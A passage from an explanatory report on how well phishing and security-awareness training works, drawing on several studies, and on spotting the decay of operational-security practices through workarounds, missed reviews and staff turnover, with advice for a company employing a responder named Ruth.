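*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest of this evidence because the researchers randomly assigned staff to different lessons or to none. They also found no link between how recently people had completed their annual security course and whether they fell for the fake emails. The choice of message mattered much more than training. Some emails fooled only 1 or 2 percent of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8 percent, according to SC Media UK.

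More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff who completed interactive lessons were 19 percent less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Some results are more favourable to training. The study in the *CERIAS 2026 Annual Security Symposium* (2026) found that people who did an interactive exercise reported modestly more suspicious messages than an untrained group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the 52 percent fall after continuous tests with immediate feedback, though its design didn't fully rule out other explanations. It also found that new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce during hiring periods but about a quarter of the failures. Their failure rate was therefore at least three times that of established staff, so Ruth's company should train new operators before their first shift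 instead of waiting for an annual course.

Training can even backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, used data from 2016 to 2020 and tried to separate the effect of clicking and then receiving a lesson from lasting differences in how often people click. Those differences explained most repeat clicking, but not all of it. The researchers suggest that harmless mistakes may embolden people. Lessons that clearly explained how to report a message, or that addressed the emotions and mental shortcuts it exploited, largely removed the remaining effect.

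There seem to be no comparable trials of whether training stops people from revealing a shift or a colleague's role. If the phishing results carry over, Ruth's company should expect little from an annual video. It would do better to practise reporting and rely on arrangements that work even when people are tired or distracted, such as hiding group memberships by default. Repeating the outside test after a course would show whether the course helped.

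### Signs of decay

Separation can weaken between tests without anyone deciding to abandon it. Responders may forward alarms to their personal phones because the duty phone is slow, or two of them may share a device when one breaks. An executive may insist on receiving the roster by ordinary email. The company should count these workarounds and exceptions, give each exception an owner and an expiry date, and apply the same rule to senior staff.

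Missed reviews are another warning sign. When GAO examined ten parts of the US Department of Defense, only the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command could show that they had carried out all four kinds of required security assessment. The Navy and Space Force had done none and blamed a lack of resources. Officials also disagreed about who was responsible for the risk from public data. One told the auditors that it was a second office's responsibility, and an official in that office said it was a third's.

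A small team is just as vulnerable if one person runs its programme and then leaves. The *OPSEC Program Self Evaluation Checklist* from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence includes checks that departing coordinators have replacements and that new ones can get training. Ruth's company could add checks for overdue equipment lists, unanswered test pages and old exposures that nobody has looked for since the last review.

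A growing number of workarounds often means that a rule is too hard to follow. Ruth should be able to tell an assessor, without getting into trouble, that she keeps the duty phone in the kitchen because it wakes the baby. The company can then find her a quieter alarm before she sleeps through a real alert.
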